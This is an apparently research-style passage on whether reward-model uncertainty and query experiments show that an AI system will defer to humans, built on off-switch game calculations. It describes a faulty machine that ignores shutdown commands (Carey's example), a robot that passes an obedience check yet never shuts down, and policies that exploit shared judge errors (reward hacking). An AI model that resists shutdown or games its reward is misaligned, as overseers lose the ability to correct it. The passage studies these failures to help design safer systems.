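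| Xu and colleagues, smallest gap | Smallest implicit reward gap | GPT-5 with correct answers | Problems solved | −1.0 to +7.1 points |
| Xu and colleagues, CoAct | Inconsistent answers and unfamiliar problems, plus self-labelled data | GPT-5 with correct answers | Problems solved | +1.3 to +9.8 points |

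## What the results can show about deference

In the experiments so far, a program had to use its whole label budget on questions. A machine that can defer can also act without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to maximise value for the human but is unsure how much the action is worth to them.

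### What asking is worth

Suppose the robot gives an action a 60% chance of being worth +1 and a 40% chance of being worth −2. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. A reliable human would allow the action if it was worth +1 and stop it otherwise, so asking is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average.

Now suppose the robot puts the chances at 99% and 1%:

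| Option | 40% chance of harm | 1% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −0.2 | 0.97 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a reliable human | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Gain from asking | 0.6 | 0.02 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Their game has no penalty for asking, so even the confident robot would ask. But if taking up the human's time with a question lowers the payoff by 0.05, the confident robot acts without asking. With these payoffs, asking is better than acting only when the robot puts the chance of harm above 2.5%.

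The robot uses its own probabilities to calculate the gain, and these may be wrong. If the action is really worth −2, the human loses 2, when asking would have lost only 0.05. Suppose 40% of the actions that the robot considers 99% safe are in fact harmful. Acting is then worth −0.2 on average and asking is worth 0.55, so the robot loses 0.75 per decision by acting, when it expected to gain 0.03. A robot that is very unsure about other actions would make the same mistake here, because deference requires high uncertainty about the particular decisions the robot gets wrong.

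Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that too much uncertainty will make an agent ineffective, while too little will make it hard to correct. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified.

Query experiments test only part of this requirement, because most acquisition functions depend only on the order of the uncertainty estimates. Suppose the correct chances of harm for three actions are 20%, 10% and 4%. All three exceed 2.5%, so the robot should ask each time. If its estimates are ten times too low, at 2%, 1% and 0.4%, the order is the same, and a rule that queries the most uncertain case first would choose the same questions. But the robot would act each time without asking, because all three estimates are below 2.5%.

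*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly says that AI judges overseeing stronger systems should have calibrated uncertainty about what the most reliable available oversight would conclude, so that they seek guidance when they need it. Still, if uncertainty estimates are all too high or too low by the same factor, developers can correct them by checking predictions against a sample of answers. Rescaling doesn't help if the estimates are in the wrong order, so the query test measures the error that is harder to fix.

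### When the true preferences lie outside the model

A reward model's uncertainty covers only the possibilities that the model can represent, as the earlier example of formal and informal replies showed. Suppose labellers prefer accurate replies, but the model's features record only how confident a reply sounds. Each training pair has one confident reply and one hesitant reply, and the confident one is more accurate in 80% of pairs. The model learns to predict that labellers will prefer the confident reply with probability 0.8. The standard error of this estimate falls from 0.04 after 100 labels to 0.004 after 10,000. But when the confident reply is false, labellers prefer the hesitant one, and the prediction is still wrong by 0.8. An ensemble doesn't help if all its members have the same features, since they will all learn the same probability.

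*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a mistake of this kind can remove a machine's reason to accept shutdown. In the example, an action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a human preference the machine doesn't know. A safe alternative is always worth 1. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the reward function, so that the machine values the action at 2 or 54.

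The faulty machine is as unsure about the human's preferences as it should be. But both of its possible values are above 1, so it takes the action whatever the human tells it. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and the action is worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The outcome in the other 95% is worth at most 2, so the average can't exceed −0.6. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

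If programmers hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the human can average 0.9, unless the machine can avoid the situation in which the human can give the command. Carey therefore favours a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system has errors.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated a robot that learned a human's preferences from orders. A robot that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. These results are some defence of large reward models, since a pretrained language model probably represents accuracy, tone and much else that people care about.

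They also found a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would do if that order were its only evidence about the human's preferences. With the right features, some set of preferences can explain almost any single order, so the robot's choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying. When features were missing, this robot did better than one without the check, and when none were missing, it did just as well.

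Carey replied with the example of a robot that can't distinguish a better action from a worse one. Whenever the human orders the better action, the robot records the order under a label that covers both. It therefore predicts the orders perfectly and passes the check, but performs the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down when ordered to.

The example with confident replies suggests a similar check for reward models. If several people agree on nearly every pair but the model can't fit more than 80% of their answers, the model probably lacks a feature. The check needs repeated labels, because with one answer per pair, disagreement between people could produce the same result.

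### Errors that every member shares

A reward model may have all the necessary features and still learn from its data to reward the wrong things. Eisenstein and colleagues found this even with separately pretrained reward models. About 8% of replies in the helpfulness data contained lists, with similar shares among preferred and rejected replies, but about half of the trained policy's replies contained them. Summaries doubled in length. Neither change could be detected from disagreement between the ensemble members.

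Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. Hard optimisation can move a policy into those regions. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that epistemic neural networks, which Dwaracherla and colleagues used for their queries, may have the same weakness.

Using models from different developers doesn't reliably solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics, using the average judgement of models from four families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising. The judges were general language models, not reward models trained on human preferences, but their errors overlapped enough for the trained model to exploit them.

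*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls confident errors "unknown unknowns" and argues that active learning can't be used to discover them. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) lists biased training data, a change in the inputs and an insufficiently flexible model among their causes. A small example in *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach* (2020) shows how uncertainty sampling can miss them. It keeps choosing points near one boundary and chooses none from an unlabeled region, where the classifier's predictions are unreliable, until it has used up all the other points.

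Online querying offers a partial answer, because labellers see what the current policy produces. If half of its replies contain lists, half of all random pairs will compare a reply that has a list with one that doesn't, and labellers can correct the bias. But this doesn't require an uncertainty estimate, and it works only after the policy's behaviour has changed.

Another approach is to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Xu and colleagues did this with their reward model, which sent uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies agents that avoid irreparable mistakes by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. Its theory assumes that similar inputs have similar outcomes, which can fail for text, where changing a single word can make a true statement false.

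### From better queries to deference, and back

An acquisition function may beat random choice for reasons other than its uncertainty estimates. Part of the gain may come from varied prompts, as with BAL-PM, or from large differences in quality, as with DeltaUCB. The strongest evidence that the uncertainty estimates help comes from comparisons that hold these factors fixed, like the BAL-PM ablation that kept the term for variety.

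Even that evidence concerns average performance. A reward model could save a third of the labels by finding most of its errors and still miss the few that would do serious harm. The value of deferring depends on the stakes of each decision, which held-out accuracy does not measure.

A failure to beat random choice doesn't rule out good deference either, because the failure can also come from noise, redundancy or equally informative pairs. Suppose a robot has learned little and correctly gives every action a 40% chance of harm. It has no reason to query one action before another, so active selection would do no better than random choice. But the robot would ask before every action and earn 0.55 on average after the penalty for asking, which is the best it can do with what it knows.

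The 2022 experiment on summaries is evidence against deference mainly because Gleave and Irving also measured the correlation between uncertainty and error, which was at most 0.36. *Random Is Hard to Beat* does not measure this correlation, and it leaves open whether its negative result would hold for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

Experiments in which a reward model can abstain are closer to deference. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. Rejecting the decisions whose winners were least stable under these distributions improved accuracy on the rest. Pan and colleagues compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on three preference datasets and found that predictions with low uncertainty were generally more accurate than randomly selected ones. But the advantage of existing methods varied between datasets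 and measures.

Xu and colleagues ran the closest test of asking. Besides improving benchmark accuracy, they used DeepSeek-R1's judgements while training a language model. When they sent DeepSeek-R1 about 18% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, the trained model won 29.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, slightly more than the 28.5% with random selection and 28.1% with no pairs sent.

An average gain also isn't enough because selecting pairs by uncertainty can do worse than selecting them at random in some categories. On RewardBench's safety questions, the reward model alone was 89.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 90.0% when the 42.5% of all pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 were chosen by uncertainty, and to 91.6% when the same number were chosen at random. The reward model got about a tenth of these safety questions wrong, but selection by uncertainty corrected few of the errors. On RM-Bench's safety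 questions, selection by uncertainty did better than random selection, with 92.7% against 91.6%, so this weakness isn't consistent across the two benchmarks.

### An agent that can go ahead without asking

In the query experiments, engineers chose the acquisition function and the number of questions. The reward model couldn't gain anything by skipping a question. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that uncertainty often doesn't reach the policy, because once the reward model is trained, the policy is optimized as if the predicted rewards were true. A reward model's uncertainty could therefore be used to select excellent questions during training, while the chatbot trained with that model never asks its users anything.

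In an assistance game, by contrast, the agent that acts is itself uncertain about the user's reward function. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives two reasons why researchers rarely train assistants this way. Planning under that uncertainty takes a lot of computation, and the method needs a realistic model of how people respond. The paper studies both problems in Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a structure without knowing what it should look like.

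Telling language models the stakes doesn't reliably make them adjust. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, let them abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The models didn't abstain more as the penalty rose, and their expected score quickly fell below that of never answering.

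Developers can instead build the calculation into the agent, as Dong, Hu and colleagues did in *Value of Information* (2026). Their agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the burden on the user, which is the same comparison as in the off-switch example. Across four tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with gains of up to 1.36 utility points when questions carried a high penalty. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that agents needed calibrated initial probabilities to make good decisions when gathering information carried a penalty. If the rule for asking is this easy to add, the main obstacle is getting good estimates, and query experiments help measure how good they are.

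*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes clarification, in which an agent asks for information but keeps control, from deferral, in which someone else decides. A preference query is closer to clarification. Timing also matters for deferral, since a person can usually prevent more harm before the agent has committed to an action. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives theoretical guarantees of high reward for agents that can ask a mentor, even in environments where some mistakes can't be undone. No labelling experiment tests whether an agent asks for help before making such a mistake, because a badly chosen query wastes only one label.

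### People who give the wrong answer

The human in the off-switch example was reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means more mistakes. When β is 1, this human allows 73% of actions worth +1 and 12% of actions worth −2.

When the robot gives the action a 40% chance of harm, asking this person is worth 0.34, down from 0.6 but still better than the alternatives. At a 1% chance of harm, asking is worth 0.72 and acting is worth 0.97, so the robot would act even if there were no penalty for asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that deferring to someone who makes mistakes is never the best choice for a machine with no uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of human error and any belief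 the robot holds, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The questions on which a reward model is most uncertain may also be the ones that people find hardest. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats labels as imperfect measurements of what people would conclude if they considered all the relevant information. A labeller who overlooks a subtle mistake in a long answer gives a clear preference, but not the one they would reach after checking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that the best rule for deferring to a human accounts for how well the human would do, instead of simply deferring where the model is most uncertain.

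Experiments with stored human judgements partly meet this objection, because they include labellers' real mistakes. BAL-PM still needed a third fewer labels on Reddit summaries. But the test set's judgements came from the same kind of labellers. If most labellers overlook the same mistake, a reward model that also fails to penalise it is scored as correct.

### A sharper test

A better experiment would compare four ways of choosing pairs, with the same starting model, label budget and pool of human answers:

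| Arm | How the program chooses pairs | What it means if uncertainty does better |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | Selection helps, for whatever reason |
| Variety only | Pairs unlike those already chosen | Variety alone doesn't explain the gain |
| Uncertainty only | Pairs with the highest epistemic uncertainty | (the arm under test) |
| Shuffled uncertainty | The same rule, after swapping scores between similar pairs | The scores contain information about individual pairs |

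Shuffling the uncertainty scores across the whole pool would amount to choosing pairs at random, so the program should swap scores only between pairs with similar topics and estimated gaps in quality. The shuffled arm would then choose about the same mix of topics and contrasts as the uncertainty arm, but not the same pairs. This is a strict comparison because the shuffled arm keeps any useful information about which topics are uncertain.

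If results varied as much as they did for Gleave and Irving's 417-million-parameter model, the experiment would need about 90 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in accuracy. With a stored pool, all the runs could use the same human answers, and with the language model frozen, each run would take little compute.

A separate audit should count confident errors that the program never queries. Researchers would set aside random pairs from the pool and add outputs from a policy optimised hard against the reward model. Several people would judge each pair, with enough time to check the details. A pair would count if the reward model confidently scored the response that most people rejected higher, and if its uncertainty was too low for the program to select the pair within its budget.

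If an audit of n confident predictions finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. In the off-switch example, acting without asking made sense only if the chance of harm was below 2.5%. Supporting a rate that low would take an audit of 120 confident predictions with no errors.

The same audit pairs could test deference directly. For each pair, the machine would either act on its own prediction or ask a person, with a fixed penalty for asking, and researchers would total its score using payoffs like those in the off-switch example. They would repeat this for several uncertainty methods and datasets, because *RewardUQ* found that the best method depends on the case. Xu and colleagues note that feeding the judge's answers back into their reward model would turn their system into a full active learning cycle, so one experiment could measure both label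 savings and deference. If the methods that saved the most labels also led to the best decisions about when to ask, that would be evidence that query experiments can stand in for tests of deference.
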